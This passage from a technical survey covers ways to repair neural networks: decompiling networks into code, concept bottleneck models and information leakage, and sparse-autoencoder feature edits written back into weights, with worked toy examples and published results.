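Goworek and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately, to translate the written network into Python. Both received the weights and the game's source code. They could analyze the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Claude finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network. Claude and Astra also agreed on how the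 network works. It ignores the bricks and uses two units to detect the ball's direction, four to calculate where the ball will come down, and the second layer to move the paddle there.

Opus 5.5 and Astra also decompiled three weaker networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1. These programs again matched the networks in every state tested, so they reproduced the flaws too. A repair needs this, and the rules extracted by Towell and Shavlik mostly failed to provide it. Someone could read the Python for the network that scored 1 and look for the reason it scored so low.

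Goworek and colleagues didn't go on to correct a decompiled program and turn it back into weights. Turning it back would probably be the least reliable step if a language model had to write the whole network again. Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as high as the Python programs it wrote for the same games, and Lehmann found a similar gap with recurrent networks. For a small fix, it would make more sense to change the few weights that implement the faulty line, which is feasible when the function of every unit is known.

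All of this concerns networks that a language model wrote. When Goworek and colleagues tested Astra on networks trained by reinforcement learning on new games, it mostly recovered the layout of the board and missed the mechanics.

### Why handwritten digits resist

The short solution to Breakout is to work out where the ball will land and go there. The input is a grid of zeros and ones, so this solution translates into a few switches. To test a task without a short solution, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, again in one reply and without access to the images.

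| Classifier | Digits recognized |
|---|---|
| Written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Same architecture as Astra's, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks detected strokes, loops and bars, then matched them against several hand-drawn variants of each digit. They recognized 74–86% of the zeros and ones but only 17–23% of the nines.

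The comparison puts Astra at a disadvantage, since the other two classifiers were fitted to data that it never saw. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write code that set all 5,994 weights of a small image network. After each of 50 attempts, the model received the network's accuracy on 10,000 training images and a table of which digits it had confused. The rules forbade fitting, regression and search. Three runs reached 88–91% on test images, up from about 71% for the first attempt of the best run. Written weights can therefore exceed the 50% that a model achieved without such feedback.

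How Claude reached this result matters more for repair. It began with hand-drawn templates, but spent 22 to 27 of the 50 steps taking measurements and ended up building its classifiers from them. The gain came largely from numbers taken from data. Recognizing a handwritten nine depends on many weak clues, such as how far the loop closes and how the tail leans, and the weight of each clue depends slightly on the others. Code can express this, but only as a long list of coefficients. The trained digit network has about 26,500 weights and biases, and unless most of them are redundant, an accurate Python version would need nearly as many numbers and be no easier to understand than the weights.

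### Programs inside ordinarily trained networks

Some networks that learned from data contain short programs. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a fully automatic method that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. MIPS searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, simplifies its weights without changing its behavior, and looks for discrete structure in the hidden states.

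For example, if the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states can be rewritten as 0.2 + 1.5k, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the network has been storing the integer k. Once every state is an integer or a string of bits, the network's behavior can be written as a lookup table, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces it. In a network trained to add binary numbers, the states formed four tight clusters, which encoded the output bit and the carry bit. The resulting program was ordinary addition with carrying.

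MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. It failed on the others for two reasons. In some networks, noise left a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so the search for a formula failed. Other networks computed with continuous quantities, as in tasks that require finding the most frequent number so far. Michaud and colleagues also dropped every task on which training fell short of 100% accuracy. That was reasonable for their purpose, but every network they decompiled was therefore already correct, so the results don't show whether MIPS can expose a fault.

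Several groups have recovered RASP programs from transformers that Tracr had compiled. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered programs from small transformers trained in the normal way. They first translate the transformer exactly into a variant of RASP with graded attention, provided that a linear function can replace each layer normalization. Each path that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string became 56 lines of code, and a four-layer model became 16,201,616 lines.

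The second step removes every part of the program that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices with simple named operations. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which count how often each character occurs and use the counts directly as scores for the answer.

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. They trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and then tested whether the models still worked on inputs of 51 to 150. Success depended heavily on this:

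| | Decompiled when the model handled longer inputs | Decompiled when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a finding about transformers, because a model that hasn't learned a general algorithm has no short program to extract. This is a problem for repair, because the method produced readable code for networks that had learned the task properly but not for those with an obvious fault. The 90% threshold is also loose for repair, since a rare fault could occur only on the 10% of inputs where the program and model differ.

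They didn't try to edit the programs or write them back to the weights. They doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, given how varied its training data is, but think it might contain small programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the induction head, an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Huang and colleagues' method found this mechanism by itself in a model trained to copy strings.

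A programming language proposed in 2026 is meant to let code be converted into a neural network and back. Its programs compile into the tensor operations used in neural networks, training adjusts the parameters, and the trained values are then written back into the source. Compiling that source again reproduces the trained network to floating-point precision. The language's developer presents this as a proof of concept for only certain parameters. It is not a general procedure for arbitrary programs or for networks that didn't start as programs in this language, and a learned decompiler for other networks is only planned. Reproducing the trained network also doesn't guarantee that the variable names still mean what they did before training, the same problem that Towell and Shavlik had with their units.

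### A specification in plain English as the source

Tasks like recognizing digits or spotting an urgent email are easier to describe than to write rules for. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a plain-language description as the source code. The compiled program runs on a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose own weights stay frozen.

Compilation has two stages. A language model first rewrites the description as a clean statement of the task with a few examples, which the small model will read along with each input. A second model, the trained compiler, reads both texts and produces a LoRA adapter for the small model. It doesn't generate the adapter's millions of numbers one by one. For each kind of weight matrix there are 64 pairs of stored matrices, Aₙ and Bₙ, and the compiler only chooses how to mix them in each layer:

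A = Σ aₙAₙ, B = Σ bₙBₙ

Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler on 10 million examples, each with a description, an input and the correct output. They ran the small model with the generated adapter, measured the error, and adjusted the compiler and the stored matrices to reduce it. Compiling a new function takes about two seconds and requires no further training.

On descriptions the compiler had never seen, the small model with a compiled adapter gave exactly the right output 73.78% of the time. With the description as an ordinary prompt and no adapter, it was right 9.84% of the time, and Qwen3-32B, which is about 50 times larger, scored 68.70%. Fine-tuning all the small model's weights on the same data gave 58.40%. For 33 out of 100 descriptions, a generated Python program got all four test cases wrong, and the compiled adapters got 63.6% of those test cases right.

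As a repair method, this covers only writing changes to the weights. The compiler can't turn an existing adapter into a description, and Zhang and colleagues call the adapter itself opaque. If a function doesn't work as intended, the user edits the description and compiles a new adapter, which fully replaces the old one. All the mixing coefficients depend on one summary vector of the description, so changing a single word could shift the weights in every layer.

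Only experiments can therefore show whether a small edit to the text produces a small, correct change in behavior, and Zhang and colleagues tested only edits that should change nothing. They added typos, grammatical errors and ambiguity to the descriptions, or paraphrased them, and compiled them again. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 63.3% with all kinds of noise combined, and to 66.1% with paraphrases. These averages don't show how many individual answers changed.

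They report no test in which they deliberately changed what a description asked for. One of their own programs would suit such a test. It labels lines in a computer log ALERT or QUIET, and its description includes a message about a saved checkpoint as an example of ALERT. Somebody could change that example's label to QUIET, compile again, and count how many checkpoint messages change to QUIET, which would measure reliability, and how many crash reports change with them, which would measure locality.

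### A language model with tables written by code

Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, applied the idea of weights as code to a whole language model in November 2026. Gemini 4 Neon designed a program that counts patterns in 31.8 billion tokens of text, such as which word tends to follow which, and stores them in tables that make up 97% of the model's stored bytes. Gradient descent trains only a network of 103 million parameters that reads the tables. Although explicit code produces the tables, Kim found that correcting facts in them fails. The tables look up the last few tokens, and just before an answer these are nearly always the wording of the question template, which many facts share. Kim instead put corrections in a layer outside both the tables and the network. Each correction is a record with a subject, a stored activation and an answer. If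 the subject appears in the recent text and the current activation is close enough to the stored one, the layer raises the answer's score. After 10,000 corrections, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases correctly, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Fine-tuning recalled at most 36.3% of the corrections, but Kim applied them in successive batches, and Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning forgets earlier corrections when they are applied this way. The records are easy to read, change and delete, but the method is closer to steering with a lookup table than to write-back, because the model's weights never change.

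## Concept bottlenecks: correcting the named concepts a model decides by

Nobody can write a short program that identifies a bird species from a photo. A concept bottleneck model leaves the hard part to an ordinary network, which turns the pixels into named properties such as "hooked beak" or "red wing". The model then predicts the species from those properties, and only this last step has to be readable.

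Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to build such a model from almost any network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match human-assigned labels for that concept. The first part of the network, g, turns the input x into concept values, c = g(x). The second part, f, computes the answer from those values alone, y = f(c).

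The restriction can have little effect on accuracy. On knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, these models graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44, while an unrestricted network had an error of 0.44. On photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, they got 20–24% wrong, while an unrestricted network got 17.5% wrong.

### Correcting a value, changing a weight

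Take a toy model that decides whether a photo shows a table. Its g produces three values between 0 and 1, and its f combines them:

score = 3 · flat top + 1 · legs + 3 · dog − 2

A positive score means "table". The model gives "dog" so much weight because most tables in its training photos had a dog beside them. One possible edit is to overwrite a wrong concept value, for example where a tablecloth caused an error in g's value for "flat top". Another is to set the weight on "dog" to zero.

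| Photo | Flat top, legs, dog | Original score | "Flat top" corrected in the first photo | Weight on "dog" set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table under a cloth | 0.2, 1, 0 | −0.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Another table under a cloth | 0.2, 1, 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Dog on a lawn | 0, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Table with a dog | 1, 1, 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Correcting the value fixes one photo but doesn't change g, so the same mistake remains in the next. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concept values for each X-ray with the true ones, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. That would help a radiologist who looks at every image anyway.

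The weight edit applies to every photo. When f is linear, its readable form and its weights are the same numbers, so there is nothing to extract or compile, and the edit changes f exactly as it appears to. The only uncertainty is about g, because changing the weight on "dog" controls the influence of dogs only if the "dog" value is the only one that depends on dogs in the photo.

### Taking the dog out of the table

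Most networks have no concept layer. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add one after training. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it and find the flat boundary that best separates the network's activations for the two groups. The vector v perpendicular to this boundary is the concept's direction. For an image with activation h, the concept value is

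c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

They then train a sparse linear f on these values. It fully replaces the network's last step, and how much performance drops depends on the list of concepts. With 170 general visual concepts, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 77.7% on a set of ten image classes and from 70.1% to 52.0% on a set of a hundred. With eight medical concepts for skin lesions, the chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one fell only from 96.3% to 94.7%.

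To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid with a second linear layer that takes the original activations as input and learns to correct f's errors. This raised accuracy on the hundred classes to 68.0%. The extra layer plays the same role as the unread remainder r in difference write-back.

They tested weight edits on ten shortcuts like the one in the toy model. In one, every training photo of a table also contained a dog, but no test photo of a table did. The simple edit set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. A second version also scaled up the remaining positive weights so that the positive weights had the same total as before the edit.

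| Accuracy | Unedited | Weight deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned on photos like the test photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Editing recovered almost half as much as fine-tuning did, without any photos from the new setting. Fine-tuning is probably the better choice for somebody who has such photos. The hybrid gained less, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that its extra layer still held information about the shortcut.

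Most of the gain came from rescaling, which is also the riskier step. In the toy model, rescaling raises the weights on "flat top" and "legs" from 3 and 1 to 5.25 and 1.75. The tables under cloths now score 0.8 and count as tables, but a chair with a "flat top" value of 0.1 now counts as a table too, because its score rises from −0.7 to about 0.3.

The researchers knew the shortcut in these ten cases. In a further study, 30 volunteers who work in machine learning had to find the shortcuts themselves in nine models. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and deleted 3.65 of them on average, in about 34 seconds. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. The hybrid gained almost as much here, so its extra layer does not always interfere with editing. These figures cover only the class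 with the shortcut, so they don't show whether the edited models made new mistakes on other classes.

### Estimating what retraining would have done

Setting a concept's weight to zero leaves the other weights unchanged, but training without that concept would have given them different values. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) estimates those values without retraining.

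They use influence functions, a statistical tool for predicting how a fitted model changes when its data change. When somebody corrects wrong concept labels in the training data, the estimate for g's weights θ is

θ_new ≈ θ − H⁻¹ (gradient on the corrected labels − gradient on the old labels)

The gradients measure how the error on those examples changes with each weight, and the matrix H describes how the total error curves around the current weights. Since the new g sends different values to f, a second update of the same type adjusts f. To remove a concept, Hu and colleagues hold its slot at zero during the calculation, which keeps the old and new matrices the same shape, and delete the slot afterwards. If f is linear, deleting a concept that is always zero doesn't change f's output.

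On the knee X-rays, removing one of the ten concepts this way took 2.4 minutes and gave an F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.840. Retraining took 259 minutes and gave 0.845. When one concept label was changed in 3% of the training examples, the edited model scored 0.881 and the retrained model 0.883. Label corrections also change g, which no edit to f can do.

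However, Hu and colleagues picked the concepts and labels for these edits at random, and none of the edits repaired an actual fault. Their results show that the shortcut calculation agrees closely with retraining, but a method that imitates retraining can be no better than retraining at removing a fault.

### Deletions that backfired

Retraining can undo the edit. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) used Waterbirds, a set of photos in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Six people deleted the background concepts from a post-hoc bottleneck with concepts expressed in words and from PIP-Net, which uses typical image patches as concepts. The table gives each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

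| | Post-hoc bottleneck | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Concepts deleted | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Deleted, then retrained on the same photos | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Deleted, then retrained with CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deleting the background concepts made the post-hoc bottleneck worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this was because it had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and relied so heavily on the background that little else was left. Ordinary retraining helped somewhat but brought in new background concepts. "Forest" and "tree" had been among the five most important concepts for land birds, and after retraining "bamboo" was among the top five.

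Their own method, CBDebug, uses the deletion to adjust the training data. It measures how strongly each photo activates the deleted concepts, then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairings of these measurements and bird labels from randomly shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a photo's pairing a probability p of being shuffled, that photo gets the weight p / (1 − p) in retraining. A water bird in a forest might have p = 0.8 and a weight of 4, while one on a beach might have p = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. CBDebug also blends images of the unwanted backgrounds into photos with low weights.

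The gains on the post-hoc bottleneck are large but vary widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between sessions. CBDebug changes the weights by training, and the person's edit to the list of concepts only determines what that training should discourage.

### When a concept value carries more than its name

A deletion can also fail because other concept values contain the deleted information. Suppose the toy model's g returns 0.4 instead of 0 for "flat top" whenever it detects a dog. A test of concept accuracy that rounds values to yes or no would miss this error, because 0.4 rounds to "no", which is correct for the dog on the lawn. But after somebody deletes the weight on "dog", that photo scores 3 × 0.4 + 1 − 2 = 0.2, so the model still classifies it as a table.

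This is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the answer as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted concept value, C the true one, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept's value can also leak information about other concepts, as "flat top" does about dogs.

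Training g and f together encourages leakage, because any useful information that g encodes in the concept values reduces the error in the answer. Training g first, on the concept labels alone, doesn't prevent it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts that researchers found leakage first in jointly trained models and then in models trained this way. Even yes-or-no concept values leak, though less, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

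In the extreme case, the names in a concept layer have nothing to do with what it computes. Suppose the original classifier multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the concept layer multiplies them by a random matrix R. If R has enough rows, there is a matrix F for which FR = W, so a linear last step can recover the original classifier's output. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bottleneck can therefore be accurate even when its concept values don't represent the concepts they are named after. Deleting the weight on "dog" in such a model would have some effect, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the influence of dogs.

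Leakage makes value corrections fail too, because overwriting a value also erases the extra information that f had learned to use. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with very little weight on concept errors, and supplying the true concepts slightly increased its error. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case with images of white blood cells. A standard bottleneck identified 98.8% of them correctly, compared with 95.9% for a version restricted to yes-or-no concept values, but correcting the standard model's concepts was ineffective. He and colleagues attribute this to severe leakage.

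High accuracy can be a sign of leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the margin by which a model outperforms the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. A model with a strict bottleneck can exceed that limit only if its predicted concepts carry information beyond the true concepts.

### Sealing the leak, or living with it

The obvious remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1. In the toy model, this turns the 0.4 into 0 and the deletion works again. But rounding can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it nearly always is. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A model with very little leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, and one with 500 unnamed units added to the concepts reached 73.3%.

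Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is worth having if it doesn't interfere with corrections. The proposed training objective therefore includes f's error when it receives the true value of every concept. Duplicating the named units in the unnamed ones then does little to reduce the training loss. There is some evidence that this works. With the added objective, an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same as in the model with little leakage, compared with 2.0 without it.

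Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argue that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage aren't enough. The first condition is that the unnamed units hold all the relevant information that the concepts lack. The second is that the information about each concept stays in that concept's own unit. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet the second condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to meeting the first, and still perform arbitrarily badly after a correct concept replaces a wrong one.

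Correcting some concepts and not others, as users will normally do, can also make a right answer wrong. This can happen in the toy model even without leakage. Suppose g overlooks the flat top of a table under a cloth and also mistakes a cushion for a dog. The score is 0.6 + 1 + 3 − 2 = 2.6, and the model gives the right answer because of two mistakes. If a user corrects only the dog, the score drops to −0.4 and the answer becomes wrong. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Combined with Espinosa Zarlenga's objective, the penalty substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections without lowering accuracy.

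Another approach limits how much information the concept values can carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with a penalty, and the models' accuracy rose with each group of concepts that the researchers corrected. Models with yes-or-no values started at a much lower accuracy and improved more slowly.

All of these remedies are designed for correcting concept values. Editing weights requires more, because deleting the weight on "dog" works only if no other input to f indicates a dog. Giving f the true concepts during training removes one reason for the network to encode dogs elsewhere, but an unnamed unit could still respond to leads and food bowls, which also suggest a dog.

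### Bottlenecks made of words

Language models have made concept bottlenecks less dependent on a fixed list of concepts. He and colleagues describe CB-LLM as turning an ordinary language model into a concept bottleneck for classifying text. CB-pLM takes a similar approach to protein design, and Guide Labs' Steerling applies the idea to a general language model.

He and colleagues' own system keeps g and uses a large language model with frozen weights for the last step. The language model receives the names of the concepts that g detected, a few candidate answers and some solved examples. With Llama 3 70B in this role, accuracy on birds was 81.5%, compared with 75.2% for the standard bottleneck and 82.5% for an unrestricted network. Accuracy on the white blood cells was 98.6%, and here correcting concepts did help. The language model only receives concepts with values above 0.5, so a value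 of 0.4 can't pass it extra information. However, the candidate answers still come from an ordinary f that uses the raw values, so some information can still leak through them.

The user edits by typing. In one example, the model mistook a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet. It changed its answer when the user wrote that the eye was white and the bill orange-red, and also when the user mentioned a feather arching forward on the head, which wasn't in the list of concepts. This is an advance on a fixed list, but each edit fixes only one case and changes no weights. For image collections without concept labels, He and colleagues had a second language model choose the corrections. Accuracy overtook that of fully trained bottlenecks within five edits, but the second model had access to the right answer, so a user who doesn't know it should expect less improvement.

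Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the list of concepts with captions. A frozen model writes several captions for each image, a program removes the names of classes and broader groups, and a text classifier learns to predict the answer from the remaining text. They describe this as free of leakage by construction, since the classifier never receives the image. It does prevent information from being hidden in numerical concept scores. But if the captions of water birds keep mentioning a beach, the classifier can learn to rely on the beach, and that fault is harder to correct than it would be with a list of concepts. A person can delete the word from one caption, but to make the classifier ignore beaches in general, they would have to change a transformer, which has no single weight for "beach".

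Shi and colleagues keep the concepts as numbers and instead remove the trained last step, which could undo a scrambled set of concepts. Their model converts both the image and the name of each possible answer into concept values, then picks the answer whose values best match the image's. Its accuracy was 3.9% lower on average than that of CLIP, the unrestricted image-and-text model they started from, after training for the particular set of images, and 9.8% lower without that training.

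### Faults that nobody put on the list

A person can delete "dog" only because someone included it in the list of concepts. Suppose an attacker has trained the toy model to call anything with a small yellow sticker a table. "Sticker" is not a listed concept, so f has no weight for it. In a strict bottleneck, the sticker can affect the output only by changing the values of the listed concepts, perhaps by pushing "flat top" to 1. A user who checks those values could notice the error and correct them for that photo, but the fault in g would remain, as a fault in the Door Corridor encoder would.

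Strict bottlenecks seem less prone to some of these faults. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training, then switched the backgrounds for the test. An unrestricted network got 63% of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48–50% wrong. They attribute the difference to concepts such as wing color being shared by many species and therefore appearing with many backgrounds. The bottleneck models' error rate is still high, and none of the listed concepts describes the background, which is the cause.

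An unnamed side channel removes even the partial protection. The sticker can then affect the answer without going through the concepts, so the answer may be wrong even when all the listed values are correct. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that such a channel prevents clean corrections, because it may carry information about the concept the user is changing. Most of the models that come closest to the accuracy of an unrestricted network have one. In the hybrid version of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a person can read and edit every weight on a named concept and still not know how much of the decision those weights control. One could lengthen the list of concepts until the side channel contributes little, but people would have to think of the missing concepts and label them, unless the concepts came from the network itself, as sparse autoencoder features do.

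## Sparse features: from an activation edit to a weight edit

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns its dictionary of directions from the first network's activations, so nobody has to list the concepts in advance. People then work out what a direction represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, write the autoencoder for an activation h as an encoder followed by a decoder:

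z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction d. The function σ sets most entries to zero. ReLU does this by replacing negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes large activations, which pushes most features to zero. TopK autoencoders usually omit the second term. The reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the dictionary does not capture.

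A transcoder has the same structure but imitates a layer. It receives the input x of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026), in *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, write it without biases as

z = ReLU(W_enc x), TC(x) = W_dec z

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, while a transcoder describes what an MLP layer does, in rules of the form "when this feature is active, add that direction". Its error is MLP(x) − TC(x), the layer's output minus the transcoder's. Xue and colleagues inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 ordinary MLP neurons without knowing which were which, and could interpret 33 of the features and 4 of the neurons.

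### Keeping the reconstruction error

An activation edit changes z to z′, for example by setting one feature to zero. Decoding z′ and putting the result back into the network discards ε. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, measured how much this can affect performance. OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, completed 68% of its simulated tasks. When they replaced the activations at one layer with unedited reconstructions, success fell to between 0 and 35%, depending on the layer. The autoencoders explained at least 91% of the variance at every layer tested, and 99.9% at one where success fell to zero. A second robot model, π0.5, kept a success rate of at least 95% with the same replacement.

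Jin and colleagues therefore add only the difference between the two decoded versions:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Since h = Dec(z) + ε, this gives h′ = Dec(z′) + ε, which leaves the error ε unchanged. This is the same idea as difference write-back, applied to activations. Multiplying feature i by α adds (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ to the activation, so the edit does nothing when the feature is inactive.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, edits an image generator this way and points out that later layers can restore the concept if only one layer is edited. Like all steering, the edit also leaves the weights unchanged.

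### Removing a direction from the weights

Suppose a matrix W writes y = Wx into the residual stream, and d is a feature direction of length 1. The part of y that lies along d is d(dᵀy). Subtracting it gives

y′ = y − d(dᵀy) = (I − ddᵀ)Wx

The new matrix is therefore

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

and W′ can never write anything along d. Any bias needs the same treatment. To keep the direction out of the stream altogether, one has to change every matrix that writes to it, including the token embeddings. The calculation needs no training data and changes each matrix by a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change. It is also possible to edit a matrix that reads from the stream. Then W′ = W(I − ddᵀ), and only that reader stops responding to the direction.

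The projection applies even when the feature is inactive, unlike the activation edit. Setting a feature to zero subtracts zd, and z is zero on most inputs. The projection subtracts (dᵀh)d on every input, including those where the feature is inactive but another active feature overlaps with d.

A toy network with two dimensions and three topics shows the difference. Golf has the direction (1, 0), tennis (0.6, 0.8) and chess (0, 1). The golf feature's activation is max(0, h₁ − 0.75h₂), which is 2 for the golf text below and 0 for the others.

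| Text about | Activation h | Golf feature set to 0 | Projection | Linear edit that subtracts h₁ − 0.75h₂ along d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Tennis | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Chess | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 2) |

The projection damages tennis because the tennis and golf directions overlap. The edit in the last column uses the encoder's formula without the maximum. It leaves tennis unchanged but adds golf to the text about chess, because the formula gives −1.5 there.

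No other linear edit can do better. A linear change that has no effect on tennis and chess also has no effect on any weighted combination of them, including golf. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If the activations where a feature is inactive span the whole space, as superposition makes likely, a linear change that affects none of them must be zero.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) uses a more general rank-one edit, ΔW = λukᵀ. The vector u determines what the edit writes, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ sets its strength. The projection is the special case u = d, k = Wᵀd, λ = −1. *Steer2Edit* chooses k so that the edit responds mainly to relevant inputs. This can help, as it does for tennis in the table, but the response is still linear. An on-off condition requires a nonlinear part of the network, such as an MLP neuron that is already inactive on most inputs.

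### Three attention heads in a particle-physics model

*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, November 2026) used feature directions to repair a real fault in OmniLearned, a transformer that analyzes jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. One of the model's uses is to pick out jets that come from a W boson. At a setting that accepted 80% of these jets, adding a single photon with 0.1% of the jet's momentum, which should have little effect, reduced the share accepted to 54%.

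The researchers traced the fault to the training data. OmniLearned was trained on several datasets, two of which had different thresholds for recording weak neutral particles. A particle below the higher threshold could appear in only one of the two, so the network learned to treat it as a sign of that dataset. Adding a photon below that threshold lowered the probability the network gave to the correct dataset from 99% to 1.5%.

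In the smallest version of the model (3.3 million parameters), three attention heads were mainly responsible. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the input of each head. At the most important head, one feature fired on every weak neutral particle they added, but on only 0.8% of the ordinary neutral particles in the dataset with the higher threshold. No single neuron separated the two groups this well. They then projected the feature's direction out of one of the matrices that control the head's attention, so the feature could no longer draw attention to a particle. They did the same for the other two heads.

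| Smallest model | Feature edit | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted response left (original = 1) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| W jets accepted with the extra photon | 78% | 79% |
| Wanted response to physical changes (original = 1) | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Parameters changed | 1,533 | 63,240 |

Accuracy on unmodified jets changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The 1,533 figure is the number of independent values needed to specify the three changes, but each rank-one change can alter many more entries of its matrix.

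The main drawback was a 22% drop in the model's response to changes that should affect its answer, such as a different spread of the particles. The projection applies to every input, so the drop may be another case of the tennis problem from the toy example. Editing fewer heads, or removing only half of each direction, preserved more of the wanted response but left more of the fault.

The repair also worked outside the task it was designed for. The researchers trained a new output layer to estimate a jet's mass. The extra photon changed the estimate by 10.6 GeV (a unit of mass and energy) on the original model, 5.0 GeV on the fine-tuned model, and 1.1 GeV on the model with the feature edit. Fine-tuning had repaired the original output more completely than the feature edit, but it left more of the fault in the shared representation.

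More heads contributed to the fault in the larger versions, which had 60 million and 400 million parameters. Editing three heads in the 60-million-parameter model left 35% of the unwanted response, and editing four in the 400-million-parameter model left 58%. Even the larger of these is small compared with current language models, so the drop in effectiveness is a bad sign for edits that depend on finding a few responsible heads.

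### Scaling a classifier's last layer

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edits the final layer of image classifiers. Let cⱼ be entry j of the chosen feature's direction. To suppress the feature, SALVE changes each weight wᵢⱼ from activation j to class i:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

With α = 2 and cⱼ = 0.3, for example, the weight shrinks to 40% of its value. The rule scales down every activation that the feature uses, regardless of what else that activation contributes to. A plus sign strengthens the feature instead.

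Flovik tested this on ResNet-18, a common image network, with ten easily distinguished classes. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes. On a set of 100 classes, where more classes shared features, the side effects were larger, but still limited.

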